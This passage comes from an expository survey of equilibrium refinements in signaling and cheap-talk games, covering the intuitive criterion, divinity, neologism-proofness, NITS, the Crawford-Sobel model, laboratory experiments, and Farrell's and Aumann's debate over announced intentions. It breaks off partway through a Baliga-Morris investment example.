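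These rules are connected to Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens's more abstract proposal that a solution should be strategically stable. Roughly, this means that whatever tiny mistakes the players might make, some equilibrium of the game with those mistakes should lie close to the solution. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that a stable solution always exists. Banks and Sobel then showed that a sequential equilibrium that is not divine can't belong to a stable set, so divinity never rules out every equilibrium. Cho and Sobel (1990) make the same argument for universal divinity, which every stable outcome of a generic signaling game satisfies. They prefer restrictions on beliefs to full stability because they find the restrictions easier to understand and work with.

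Some doubtful equilibria satisfy even stability. *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (Eső and Schummer, 2008) gives an example in which an employee, who is equally likely to be quantitative or not, decides whether to get an MBA. If she doesn't, everyone gets a payoff of 2. If she does, her employer can make her chief financial officer or head of human resources, or leave her in her job with a raise.

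| Type with an MBA | Human resources | Finance | Same job with a raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Not quantitative | 1, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

In one equilibrium, both types get an MBA, the employer gives them a raise, and everyone's payoff is 3. In another, nobody gets an MBA because the employer would move anyone who had one to human resources. This second equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, D1 and stability. Both types could gain from an MBA if the employer responded with a raise, so step 1 excludes neither, and the employer can keep the belief that deters them both.

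Eső and Schummer propose a different test. They look for a group of types who would all gain from sending the off-path message, whatever probabilities the receiver assigned to the types within the group, while every type outside the group could lose by sending it. If exactly one such group exists, the equilibrium is vulnerable. Here the only such group is the quantitative type alone. In Kreps's example each type alone forms such a group, so there are two, and the pooling equilibrium is not vulnerable.

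### Stiglitz's objection

Cho and Kreps wrote that their criterion was "not completely intuitive", and they credited the economist Joseph Stiglitz with an objection to it. Zeng works out the objection in Spence's game. Suppose 90 percent of workers have productivity 2 and the rest have productivity 1. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.9.

The intuitive criterion rejects this outcome. Getting 0.15 units of education costs the less productive worker 0.15 and the more productive worker 0.075. Firms would pay at most 2, so the less productive worker could get at most 1.85 by deviating to this level. That is below 1.9, so step 1 excludes her. Firms must therefore believe that anyone with 0.15 units is the more productive type and pay her 2. The more productive worker would then get 1.925, so she deviates.

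Stiglitz argues that firms must take this reasoning further. If more productive workers get 0.15 units of education, firms should infer that anyone with none is less productive and pay her 1. She would then do better to get 0.15 units too, which would leave her with 1.85. But if both types get 0.15 units, firms learn nothing from it and pay 1.9. The more productive worker then ends up with 1.825, less than the 1.9 she started with, so she should not have deviated.

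The criterion thus changes the belief about the off-path message but not the belief about the message in use, although the two beliefs can't both be right. With two types of worker, it always selects the least-cost separating equilibrium, which gives the more productive worker 1.5 and the less productive worker 1, however rare the less productive workers are. It does so even when only one worker in a million is less productive, and everyone would get almost 2 if nobody got any education.

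Kreps and Sobel describe the underlying assumption as treating the equilibrium as a status quo. A sender can count on her equilibrium payoff and deviates only to improve on it. But if the equilibrium is suspect, she can't be sure of that payoff.

The objection isn't decisive, because it also stops the reasoning at a convenient point. If the more productive workers see that deviating is useless, they won't deviate, so 0.15 units is again an off-path message and firms still need some belief about it. The argument does show that the criterion's inference holds for only one round of reasoning.

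### Comparing whole equilibria

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, responded by comparing complete equilibria, in which all the beliefs are consistent with one another. Roughly, one equilibrium defeats another if some types send a message in the first that nobody sends in the second, all of those types prefer the first, and the receiver's belief about that message in the second does not reflect this.

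With 90 percent productive workers, this test reverses the earlier result. Nobody has 0.1 units of education in the least-cost separating equilibrium, but in another equilibrium everyone does, and the two types get 1.8 and 1.85 instead of 1 and 1.5. Both types prefer this equilibrium, so it defeats separation. Pooling on no education gives both types even more and is undefeated. When fewer than half of the workers are productive, separation defeats pooling because the more productive worker prefers 1.5 to the pooled wage. Harsanyi and Selten's theory switches at the same threshold.

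The drawback is that both equilibria of the beer-quiche game now survive the undefeated test. Only the equilibrium in which both types drink beer could defeat the quiche equilibrium, and for that, every type that drinks beer would have to prefer the beer equilibrium. Wimps prefer the quiche equilibrium.

Zeng's persuasiveness criterion is meant to handle both games. It allows one type's move to lead another type to follow. Surly senders prefer the beer equilibrium, so the receiver expects them to have beer. He infers that anyone who still has quiche is a wimp and fights her, which leaves her with a payoff of 1. She would get 2 by having beer with the surly senders, so she switches too. Zeng calls this unraveling. It doesn't work in the other direction, because if wimps moved to quiche, the remaining beer drinkers would all be surly and would be happy to stay.

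Zeng proves that, in games like Spence's, the criterion selects the equilibrium that the most productive type likes best. That is attractive with two types but less so with three. Suppose workers have productivity 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. If nobody gets education, everyone earns 2.1. In the equilibrium that Zeng's criterion selects, the top two types get the same level of education, and the payoffs are 1, 1.85 and 2.13. The most productive type gains 0.03, while the middle type loses 0.25 and the least productive loses 1.1. The middle type gets the education only because she would otherwise be grouped with the least productive and earn 1.36. The undefeated test keeps both this equilibrium and the one without education.

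In Kreps's example, each separating equilibrium is more persuasive than the other, so ranking by persuasiveness is circular. Both are more persuasive than pooling. Zeng still expects pooling, so that prediction doesn't come from the ranking.

### Beliefs that come from experience

All of these rules specify how the receiver interprets messages that are never sent in equilibrium. In Fudenberg and He's model, senders do send such messages. Large populations of senders and receivers meet at random, and new players constantly replace old ones. Newcomers don't know how others play, and each learns only from her own matches. A patient young sender will therefore try messages that look bad at first, in case the response is better than she expects. Receivers see these experiments and update by Bayes' rule.

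The game with "in" and "out" shows why this favors one equilibrium. Suppose one high type, one low type and one receiver play it repeatedly, and both senders initially think the receiver is more likely to choose down than up. If the senders care only about the present, both stay out. They then never see a response that could change their beliefs, so the doubtful equilibrium persists.

If they are patient, they try going in. The high type always gets 1 more from going in than the low type does, so after the same discouraging experiences she keeps trying at least as long. The receiver therefore sees the high type go in at least as often as the low type. After enough experiments, he believes the probability of a high type is above 1/3 and responds with up from then on. In one of Fudenberg and He's numerical examples, players who give no weight to the future end up staying outside, while those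 with a discount factor of at least 0.92 end up with the high type going in and the receiver responding with up.

A similar result holds for large populations. In the beer-quiche game, surly senders experiment with beer at least as often as wimps do, so seeing beer doesn't make experienced receivers think the sender is more likely to be a wimp. When 90 percent of senders are surly, these receivers don't fight someone who drinks beer, and the quiche equilibrium can't last. If the two types were equally common, the fact that surly senders experiment at least as often would not be enough by itself, because a receiver who assigns each type a probability of exactly 1/2 is willing to fight.

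What players know about each other's payoffs affects which experiments they try. A sender who knows that no sensible receiver would give a certain response won't experiment in the hope of getting it. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, add this knowledge to a model of learning and derive two conditions on equilibria. Patient learning can lead only to equilibria that meet the weaker condition, as every divine equilibrium does. It can lead to every equilibrium that meets the stronger condition, and all of these are universally divine. This makes divinity a fair approximation to what patient learners would reach, which is a better argument for it than an appeal to intuition.

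Learning also offers a partial answer to Stiglitz. If only a few productive workers try 0.15 units of education at any time, the pool of workers without education hardly changes, and firms can hold both beliefs at once. But once many of them have learned that it benefits them, the pool gets worse, and his argument applies. Zeng reports that Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson studied the two-type Spence game in a dynamic model with occasional random changes in behavior. The outcomes to which the population kept returning always included the equilibrium that productive workers like best, but sometimes excluded the least-cost separating equilibrium.

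### When every message is in use

Criteria that restrict off-path beliefs cannot eliminate an equilibrium in which no message is off-path. The intuitive criterion therefore eliminated neither separating equilibrium of the illustrative game, and divinity, D1 and stability also cannot select between the one with a payoff of 9 and the one with a payoff of 7.

The same thing can happen in a version of Spence's game. Zeng takes an example from Cho and Sobel in which education is either 0 or 1, the two types are equally likely, and their productivities are 2/3 and 1. Education costs the less productive worker 1/2 and the more productive worker 1/4. There are three equilibria. If nobody gets education, both types get 5/6. If the types separate, they get 2/3 and 3/4. In the third, the more productive worker randomizes and both get 3/4. All three pass D1, although both types prefer the first. The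 more productive worker cannot signal this preference with an unusual message, because she would like to send "no education", which workers already send in every equilibrium.

Persuasiveness can select an equilibrium here because it also allows messages already in use to be reinterpreted. It selects pooling in the Spence example and, in the illustrative game, the direct equilibrium, which every type of sender prefers. Much like payoff dominance, it assumes that the receiver will expect the sender to aim for her preferred equilibrium. But he should act on that expectation only if he is at least 7/8 sure of it.

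Cheap talk is the extreme case, because restrictions on off-path beliefs can't rule out any equilibrium outcome. A babbling sender can keep every message in use by randomizing, and a similar method works for any equilibrium of any cheap-talk game. If the scout carries a blue cloth that she never uses, she could sometimes tie it in place of white, and the driver could treat the two alike. Persuasiveness selects a working code over babbling when the players' interests agree. It doesn't select between white for north and white for south, because it doesn't distinguish equilibria that give every type of sender the same payoff.

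### What people do in the laboratory

Banks and colleagues designed their experiment to find out how strict a refinement people's play satisfies. They used games with two equally likely types, three messages and three actions. Six of the contrasts compared two pooling equilibria in the same game, only one of which passed a given test. One contrast, for example, compared an equilibrium that satisfies the intuitive criterion with one that is sequential but fails the criterion.

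Students from three universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory took part in 13 sessions. In each period, six people formed three random, anonymous pairs. They usually played a game for ten periods before moving to another, and they earned about $20 on average. The table shows the percentage of pairs that reached each equilibrium in periods 6 to 10. The "never a weak best response" test is slightly stricter than universal divinity and slightly weaker than stability.

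| Test that separates the two equilibria | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73 | 22 | 5 |
| Intuitive criterion | 68 | 3 | 29 |
| Divinity | 43 | 10 | 47 |
| Universal divinity | 37 | 32 | 31 |
| Never a weak best response | 20 | 43 | 37 |
| Stability | 56 | 6 | 38 |

Because the tests are nested, Banks and colleagues warn against reading the first rows as evidence that people follow the simpler tests but not the subtler ones, with stability as an anomaly. The equilibrium that passes is stable in all six contrasts, yet people played it between 20 and 73 percent of the time. No refinement predicted well in every game.

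The payoffs explain part of the variation. In the first and last rows, the equilibrium that passed the test also paid both types of sender more, so senders had a simpler reason to aim for it. In the universal divinity row it paid both types less, and the pairs split almost evenly. The result for the intuitive criterion is the most impressive, because one type of sender preferred the equilibrium that fails the criterion and pairs still reached that equilibrium only 3 percent of the time. When the experimenters ran that game for 20 periods, every pair in the last ten periods played the intuitive equilibrium.

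Senders caused most of the departures from equilibrium. The theory predicted that both types would send the same message, but each type tended to send the message from the equilibrium that was better for that type. In the intuitive criterion game, 90 percent of one type sent the intuitive message, compared with 50 percent of the other. Simple decision rules, such as choosing the message with the highest worst-case payoff, didn't explain these choices, although senders followed the rules more than 80 percent of the time when all of them selected the same message.

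A later experiment favors the replies to Stiglitz. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, studied choices in a business setting where a firm knows something that an outside investor doesn't. The intuitive criterion was a poor predictor of people's choices, and the undefeated test was a better one.

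## Using literal meaning to choose among cheap-talk equilibria

Suppose the scout carries a pencil and paper instead of cloths. If the driver finds a note that reads "the north bridge stands", he knows what it means, because they both speak English. He only has to decide whether to believe it, and he should, because he and the scout want the same thing. Yet babbling, in which he ignores the note, is still an equilibrium.

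Farrell's *Credible neologisms in games of communication* (1985) proposed a way to rule this out. His *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) assumes that players who share a language understand even an unexpected message, though the receiver may doubt that it is true.

### Credible neologisms

Farrell calls a message that nobody sends in equilibrium a neologism. He assumes that for every group K of types there is an unused message that means "my type is in K". If the receiver believes it, he rules out all the other types, keeps the types in K in their prior proportions and takes his best action. The neologism is credible if

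1. every type in K would then get strictly more than in the equilibrium, and
2. no type outside K would get more than in the equilibrium.

A neologism is credible relative to an equilibrium if the types that want the receiver to believe it are exactly the types it names. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no neologism is credible relative to it.

*Why Lying Pays* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2005) uses a game like the scout's game with the ford. Types A and B are equally likely. Action X suits A, Y suits B, and Z is safe. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

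| Type | Receiver takes X | Receiver takes Y | Receiver takes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

Under babbling, the receiver takes Z because X and Y each give him only 2.5 on average. Both sender types then get 3. If the sender says "I am type A" and the receiver believes her, he takes X, which gives type A 4 instead of 3. Type B would get only 1 by saying the same thing, so the neologism is credible and babbling fails the test. The separating equilibria pass because everyone already gets 4.

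Literal meaning therefore rules out babbling here, which restrictions on off-path beliefs couldn't do. It is less help in choosing between codes. In one separating equilibrium, type A says "I am type B", type B says "I am type A", and the receiver infers the correct type from each message. Everyone gets 4, so this equilibrium is also neologism-proof. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, count this as one limit of Farrell's idea, which gives literal meaning to unused messages but leaves the meanings of used messages as arbitrary as before.

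The test also needs unused messages, and a babbling sender who picks at random from the whole language leaves none. Farrell thinks such babbling is implausible, for instance because people prefer short, simple messages.

### A game in which every equilibrium fails

Kawagoe and Takizawa also use a game in which type A wants the receiver to identify her and type B doesn't. The receiver's payoffs are the same as before.

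| Type | Receiver takes X | Receiver takes Y | Receiver takes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

The types can't separate, because type B would get 2 by revealing herself and 3 by passing as type A. In every equilibrium the receiver takes Z, which gives type A 2 and type B 4. "I am type A" is then a credible neologism, because if the receiver believes it, type A gets 4 instead of 2, while type B would get 3 instead of 4. So no equilibrium is neologism-proof.

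Stiglitz's objection to the intuitive criterion also applies here. If type A always identifies herself, the receiver should conclude that anyone who doesn't is type B, and take Y. Type B then gets 2, so she does better by also saying "I am type A." Once both types say it, the receiver learns nothing and returns to Z.

### Stricter definitions of credibility

Matthew Rabin (1990) defines credibility without starting from an equilibrium. As Kreps and Sobel summarize it, the statement "my type is in J" is credible if every type in J gets its best possible payoff when the receiver believes the statement, and the receiver's best action stays the same when he allows for certain other types that might also make it. In a credible message equilibrium, no type could gain by sending a credible message.

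In the common-interest game, "I am type A" is credible in Rabin's sense too, so his concept also rules out babbling. In the game with conflict, the statement still gives type A her best payoff, but type B might make it too, because she would rather pass as type A than be recognized. If she does, the probability of type A falls back to 1/2 and the receiver's best action changes from X to Z. The statement therefore isn't credible, and the concept doesn't rule out babbling. Rabin proved that every finite cheap-talk game has a credible message equilibrium. But few statements give every type they name its best possible payoff, so the concept often eliminates no equilibria.

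Farrell's test can also be too weak, because it considers one new message at a time. Suppose that each type gets 4 if the receiver identifies her, 3 if he mistakes her for the other type and 2 if he takes Z, and that his own payoffs are as before. Babbling gives both types 2. Both types would gain if he believed "I am type A", so that message isn't credible, and neither is "I am type B" for the same reason. "I am type A or type B" gives him no information. Babbling is therefore neologism-proof, even though both types would gain if both told the truth.

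*Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1990) solves this by letting several types deviate together with different messages. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* illustrates such an announcement, in which the sender says that she is type a or type b, that either type would say which she was, and that she is a. The receiver interprets her message as part of a plan. In the example, each type prefers her own part of the plan to the other's, so the announcement is credible and the babbling equilibrium does not survive.

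Matthews and colleagues proposed three tests of different strength. All three require that no deviating type loses and at least one gains, that no other type wants to join the deviation, and that no deviating type would rather send another deviating type's message.

- Strong announcement-proofness rejects an equilibrium if any announcement meets these conditions.
- Announcement-proofness adds a condition for choosing between rival announcements. A type that figures in two of them may prefer one, and then the receiver can't count on her making the other. The test therefore ignores an announcement if some type would do better under a rival.
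- Weak announcement-proofness considers only announcements that are part of another equilibrium, which answers Stiglitz. In the game with conflict, type A's announcement leads to no new equilibrium, so babbling passes this test and fails the other two.

Choosing between rival announcements is itself a coordination problem, and *Coordination and weak announcement proofness* (Conlon, 1997) shows that, as a result, the weak test isn't always weaker than announcement-proofness. The weak test excludes rivals that aren't part of an equilibrium, and excluding a rival can make an announcement credible when that rival would otherwise have made it fail.

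Conlon also shows that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, the weak test usually selects it. Payoff dominance also selects it, but the announcement gives the receiver another reason to expect it, since the sender has in effect told him which equilibrium she means.

### The Crawford-Sobel model

Economists often try these tests on the model that Crawford and Sobel introduced in 1982. In its standard example, the type t is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the receiver's action a is also a number. His payoff is −(a − t)², so he wants to match the type. The sender's payoff is −(a − t − b)², so she wants an action higher than her type by b, her bias. For example, she could be a division manager who reports how much money her project needs and would always like a little more.

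She can't simply report t. If the receiver believed her reports, she would add b to each one. In equilibrium the types divide into intervals, all types in an interval send the same message, and the receiver takes the midpoint of the interval. A type at the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints, so her ideal action lies halfway between them. If tᵢ is the boundary and tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries on either side of it, this means

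½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2] = tᵢ + b,

which simplifies to

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it, so high reports are vaguer than low ones.

When b is 1/20, each interval is 0.2 wider than the last. Two intervals have widths w and w + 0.2, which must sum to 1, so w is 0.4. Three intervals require 3w + 0.6 = 1, so w is about 0.133. Four intervals don't fit, because their total width would be more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The game therefore has three equilibrium outcomes, with one, two or three intervals.

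| Intervals | Cut-offs | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

In every equilibrium, the sender's expected loss is b², or 0.0025, more than the receiver's. Before she learns her type, both players therefore rank the equilibria in the same order and prefer the one with the most intervals. Once she knows her type, they may disagree. A sender of type 0.45 wants an action of 0.5, which she gets under babbling, but in either of the other equilibria the action is 0.2 away from that. For this reason Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find it compelling to choose the equilibrium that both players prefer before the type is known.

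Farrell's test rejects all three equilibria. In the three-interval equilibrium, suppose the sender says "my type is above 0.756". A receiver who believes her takes the midpoint, 0.878. A sender of type 0.756 wants 0.806, which is as far from 0.878 as it is from 0.733, the action she gets in equilibrium. Only higher types gain from the message, and all of them do, so it is credible. The same argument rejects babbling and the two-interval equilibrium, with cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.733.

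The deviation does not lead to a stable outcome. Once the types above 0.756 separate, the types left in the top interval run from 0.467 to 0.756, and the receiver should respond to their message with 0.611. A sender of type 0.7 then prefers to claim to be above 0.756.

Chen and colleagues note that in this example announcement-proofness also eliminates every equilibrium whenever there are several, while Rabin's concept eliminates none. Neither concept therefore helps choose among the equilibria.

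### The type that nobody wants to imitate

Chen and colleagues propose a condition, "no incentive to separate" (NITS), that selects among cheap-talk equilibria. An equilibrium satisfies NITS if the lowest sender type gets at least as high a payoff as she would if the receiver knew her type.

With b = 1/20, type 0 wants an action of 0.05. If the receiver knew her type, he would take 0, which is 0.05 too low for her. His action is 0.45 too high under babbling and 0.15 too high in the equilibrium with two intervals, so in both she would rather reveal her type. In the equilibrium with three intervals it is only 0.017 too high, so only that equilibrium satisfies the condition.

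The same holds for any bias in this example. Type 0 prefers to reveal herself exactly when the first action is above 2b, that is, when the first interval is wider than 4b. If an equilibrium has N intervals and the first has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 4b × N(N − 1)/2 = 1. Another interval fits if 4b × N(N + 1)/2 is less than 1, which simplifies to w > 4b. So type 0 wants to reveal herself exactly when a more informative equilibrium exists. Chen and colleagues prove that the most informative equilibrium always satisfies NITS. They also prove that no other equilibrium does under a regularity condition from Crawford and Sobel, which the example meets.

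Without that condition, NITS can leave more than one equilibrium. With three equally likely types, 0, 1/2 and 1, and a bias below 1/4, babbling fails NITS, but full revelation and an equilibrium that separates only type 0 both satisfy it.

NITS uses only part of Farrell's test. Chen and colleagues show that in any equilibrium that fails NITS, the lowest types have a credible neologism. Under babbling it is "my type is below 0.267", and with two intervals it is "my type is below 0.067". With three intervals, only high types have a credible neologism.

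There is a case for believing senders who claim to be low types but not those who claim to be high types, since a sender generally wants to seem higher than she is. Chen and colleagues support this with variations on the game. In one, a sender can prove that her type is no higher than it is. For example, a committee that meets behind closed doors can pretend to have deliberated for longer than it did, but it can't come out before it has reached a decision. Allowing such proof eliminates every equilibrium that fails NITS and adds no new outcomes. If senders could instead prove that their types were no lower than they are, every type would reveal itself.

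In another variation, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes whatever he hears. In a third, the sender pays a small cost for lying. As these disturbances shrink to zero, the equilibria in which higher types send higher messages approach equilibria that satisfy NITS. When lying is costly, the receiver must also answer higher messages with higher actions. If they let higher types send lower messages, Chen and colleagues can reach any equilibrium of the original game as the chance of honest and credulous players shrinks to zero, in a version with finitely many types, messages and actions.

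### Deleting dominated strategies

Gordon and colleagues build the shared language into the rules of the game. Messages are ordered, for example from low to high, and it is common knowledge that higher types never send lower messages and that the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. They then delete weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

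In the scout's game, let south be low and north be high, for both types and messages. Requiring strategies to respect this order rules out the crossed code and the crossed reading. The direct code then yields a payoff of 2 against the direct reading and 1 against a driver who ignores the message, while a constant code always yields 1. The direct code is therefore weakly dominant, as is the driver's direct reading, and deleting weakly dominated strategies removes babbling. Both steps are needed. Without the order, each code does worse than babbling against the opposite reading, so nothing is dominated, and without the deletion, babbling is still an equilibrium.

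The order also selects one of the two working codes, which Farrell's test couldn't do, but it does so by assumption. Strangers with a white and a red cloth have no such order, unlike players who know that "north" goes with north.

In the Crawford-Sobel example the deletion takes many rounds. Let b be 1/20 again, with a low, a middle and a high message.

1. The types that send the high message form an interval that ends at 1, so the receiver should answer it with at least 0.5. Likewise, he should answer the low message with at most 0.5.
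2. Types below 0.2 want an action below 0.25, so they do better with the middle message than with the high one. Types above 0.7 do better with the middle message than with the low one.
3. The receiver should now answer the high message with at least 0.6 and the low one with at most 0.35.

The bounds keep tightening until only the equilibrium with three intervals is left. Gordon and colleagues prove that the most informative outcome survives in this way whenever Crawford and Sobel's regularity condition holds and there are enough messages. The strongest version of the result, in which the order of deletion doesn't matter, requires a refined notion of dominance that compares the receiver's answers message by message. They also show that players who keep switching to their best replies reach the same outcome from any starting point that respects the order of the messages.

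If there are more messages than intervals, the sender uses only the highest messages. On a scale from 1 to 10, the lowest types would describe themselves as an 8. All types exaggerate, and the receiver takes this into account.

### Experiments with literal messages

Kawagoe and Takizawa ran their games with Japanese undergraduates in 1999. The two types were equally likely, and the only messages were "I am type A" and "I am type B". In each of 13 rounds, six pairs played while a thirteenth student waited. Partners and roles changed from round to round, and everyone saw the results on a blackboard.

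In the common-interest game, senders told the truth in 225 of 234 plays, and receivers acted on the message in 198. Babbling, which fails Farrell's test, was rare.

The results were different in the game in which no equilibrium is neologism-proof. In the two sessions that concentrated on it, type A senders said "I am type A" in 64 of 78 plays, and type B senders said it in 54 of 78. Receivers who heard this message took the safe action 55 percent of the time, but a third of the time they believed it and chose X. They should not have, because only 54 percent of these messages came from type A, and X is the best action only when the probability of type A is above two-thirds. Every equilibrium predicts the safe action, but receivers took it about half the time overall, with no trend toward it over the rounds.

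Kawagoe and Takizawa call the receivers' behavior "truth bias". Receivers would be right to believe the message if more than half of all senders always told the truth, but type B senders told the truth in only 24 of 78 plays. When people believe cheap talk that the incentives give them no reason to believe, Farrell and Rabin take this as suggesting that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying.

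In a third game, both types of sender would have preferred to hide their type, and most refinements predict babbling. Senders still told the truth in 66 of 78 plays. Lai and Lim argue that this isn't evidence against Farrell's theory, because the students had no way to say "I won't tell you" and so no neologism to use.

Lai and Lim tested this point directly with students in Hong Kong. In both of their games, types s and t are equally likely, and L is the receiver's best action if he learns nothing.

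| Game and type | Receiver takes L | Receiver takes C | Receiver takes R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, type s | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 1, type t | 30, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |
| Game 2, type s | 50, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 2, type t | 10, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |

In both games the sender gets 20 from full revelation and an average of 30 from babbling, so her average payoffs don't explain any difference between the games. In game 1, both types gain if the receiver believes "I won't tell you", so the message is credible and rules out full revelation. In game 2, only type s gains, so the message isn't credible, and of the two outcomes only full revelation survives.

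Each version had 40 players in four separate groups and lasted 20 rounds. Lai and Lim counted how often the sender told the truth and the receiver acted on it.

| Game | Without "I won't tell you" | With "I won't tell you" |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 (credible) | 66% | 21% |
| Game 2 (not credible) | 55% | 39% |

The drop was statistically significant in game 1 but not in game 2. With the extra message available, full revelation was significantly more common in game 2 than in game 1. Senders' choices fit the theory too. In game 1, both types used "I won't tell you" 45 percent of the time, while in game 2 type s used it 58 percent of the time and type t 31 percent.

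The levels fit less well than the differences. Full revelation in game 2 happened in only 39 percent of plays, even though that outcome should have survived. Type s had a good reason to deviate, because receivers answered "I won't tell you" with L more than half the time, which gave her 50. L was also a reasonable response for receivers, since about 65 percent of those messages came from type s, and at that rate L gives them 20 and C about 19.6.

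In game 1, a credible neologism disrupted full revelation, as it was supposed to, but the players who left that equilibrium didn't reach babbling, which would have paid senders 30. Senders instead averaged 19.48, because receivers often took the wrong one of the two risky actions.

Lai and Lim also repeated the games with symbols that had no meaning at first. Groups of four played 20 rounds with "$" and "%", and then the experimenters added "&". They looked only at the groups in which the first two symbols had come to stand for different types. In three of six such groups in game 1, "&" came to mean that the sender could be either type, compared with one of nine in game 2. Farrell's reasoning predicts this pattern even without a common language, but the number of groups is tiny.

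Each equilibrium either passes or fails the tests of Farrell and his successors, so the tests cannot help choose among equilibria when all of them fail. De Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal, whose work Lai and Lim describe, instead measure how often senders could credibly deviate from an equilibrium and how much they would gain. In their experiments, neologism-proofness predicted well when it picked out a single equilibrium. When it did not, the equilibrium that their measure rated most stable predicted best.

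## Whether announcing one's intention solves the problem

Before the scout leaves for the river, she could tell the driver "white will mean north". Until now the sender has talked about her type, and only the receiver has acted afterwards. Here the scout doesn't yet know which bridge stands, so she is talking about her plan, and both players still have to act. She will choose a cloth, and he will choose a road. Nothing binds her to the plan, so he has to decide whether the announcement tells him anything.

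### Farrell's argument

Farrell argued in 1988 that a listener should believe a speaker's statement of a plan if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call such a statement self-committing. Their example is a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railroad station. Susan and Roberto want to eat together but are leaving in separate cars. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, whoever is at a good restaurant gets 0 and whoever is at the station gets −2.

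Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2". If Roberto believes her, he goes there, and then she wants to go there too, so the statement is self-committing. It is also self-signaling, which means she wants him to believe it only if it is true. If she were going to Eatery 3, she would not want him to believe she was going to Eatery 2, because she would then eat alone.

If Susan and Roberto both know that listeners believe statements of this kind, Susan can guarantee herself a payoff of 3 by naming any good restaurant. She can't get more by staying silent, and she may get much less. Relying on a customary meeting place may also be worse than talking. If people in this town who forget to arrange a place always go to the station, Susan and Roberto will meet there but get only 1 each.

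The announcement "White will mean north" is also self-committing and self-signaling. It is self-committing because, if the driver believes it, the scout does best to tie white when the north bridge stands. It is self-signaling because, if she were planning the opposite code, she would want him to read the cloths the opposite way. The same holds in Kreps's example if the sender announces, before she learns her type, that m₂ will mean t₁. So if the players already share a language, one announcement could solve the coordination problem in either game, even though their payoffs favor neither separating equilibrium.

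Announcing an intention achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both are lazy. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the lazy one gets 8. The message "I will work hard" is not self-committing, because the speaker does better by being lazy whatever the other does. It isn't self-signaling either, because a speaker who plans to be lazy also wants the other to work hard.

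### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann's 1990 example, a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the illustrative game, lies between these cases. If both players hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8.

Suppose the sender says "I will hunt stag". The statement is self-committing, because if the receiver believes it and hunts stag, the sender gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. But if she doubts that he will listen and has decided to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 if he hunts stag and 7 if he doesn't, so she still wants him to believe her. She would make the same announcement whatever her plan, and Aumann concluded that the receiver learns nothing from it about what she will do.

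Farrell knew the argument before Aumann published it and accepted part of it. In a 1988 passage that Charness quotes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), he called it compelling when the speaker picks her move before her message. When she speaks first, he thought, "matters are rather unclear". A speaker who expects the receiver to believe her has no reason to hunt rabbits. Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's objection seriously but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to get the players to hunt the stag.

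The sender should keep her word only if she is at least 7/8 sure that the receiver will believe her, and he should believe her only if he is at least 7/8 sure that she will keep it. Each would need the same confidence without the announcement. The announcement helps if it raises their confidence above 7/8, but the payoffs give no reason to expect that it will.

Aumann's objection also applies to the illustrative game, because a sender who plans to use the crossed code still gains if the receiver believes an announcement of the direct code.

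Players often want others to cooperate whether or not they intend to cooperate themselves. A bank's depositors, even those about to withdraw, want the others to leave their money in. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output until one of them cheats. The proposal is self-committing because this arrangement can be an equilibrium, but a firm that planned to cheat would also make it. If Aumann were entirely right, such invitations would be harmless. Antitrust law treats them as harmful, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports the law.

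### A sender who may have no intention of cooperating

The dispute is hard to settle within the stag hunt because the sender who plans to hunt rabbits is hypothetical. In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Baliga and Morris (2002) give the sender private information, which makes such a sender a real possibility. They can then use ordinary perfect Bayesian equilibrium, with no special rule about which statements are credible.

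In one example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing returns 100, but only if both firms invest. When one firm invests, the other receives a spillover x whether or not it also invests. The receiver's cost of investing is known to be 90. The sender's cost is 90 with probability 0.8 and 110 with probability 0.2, and at 110 the sender never invests.

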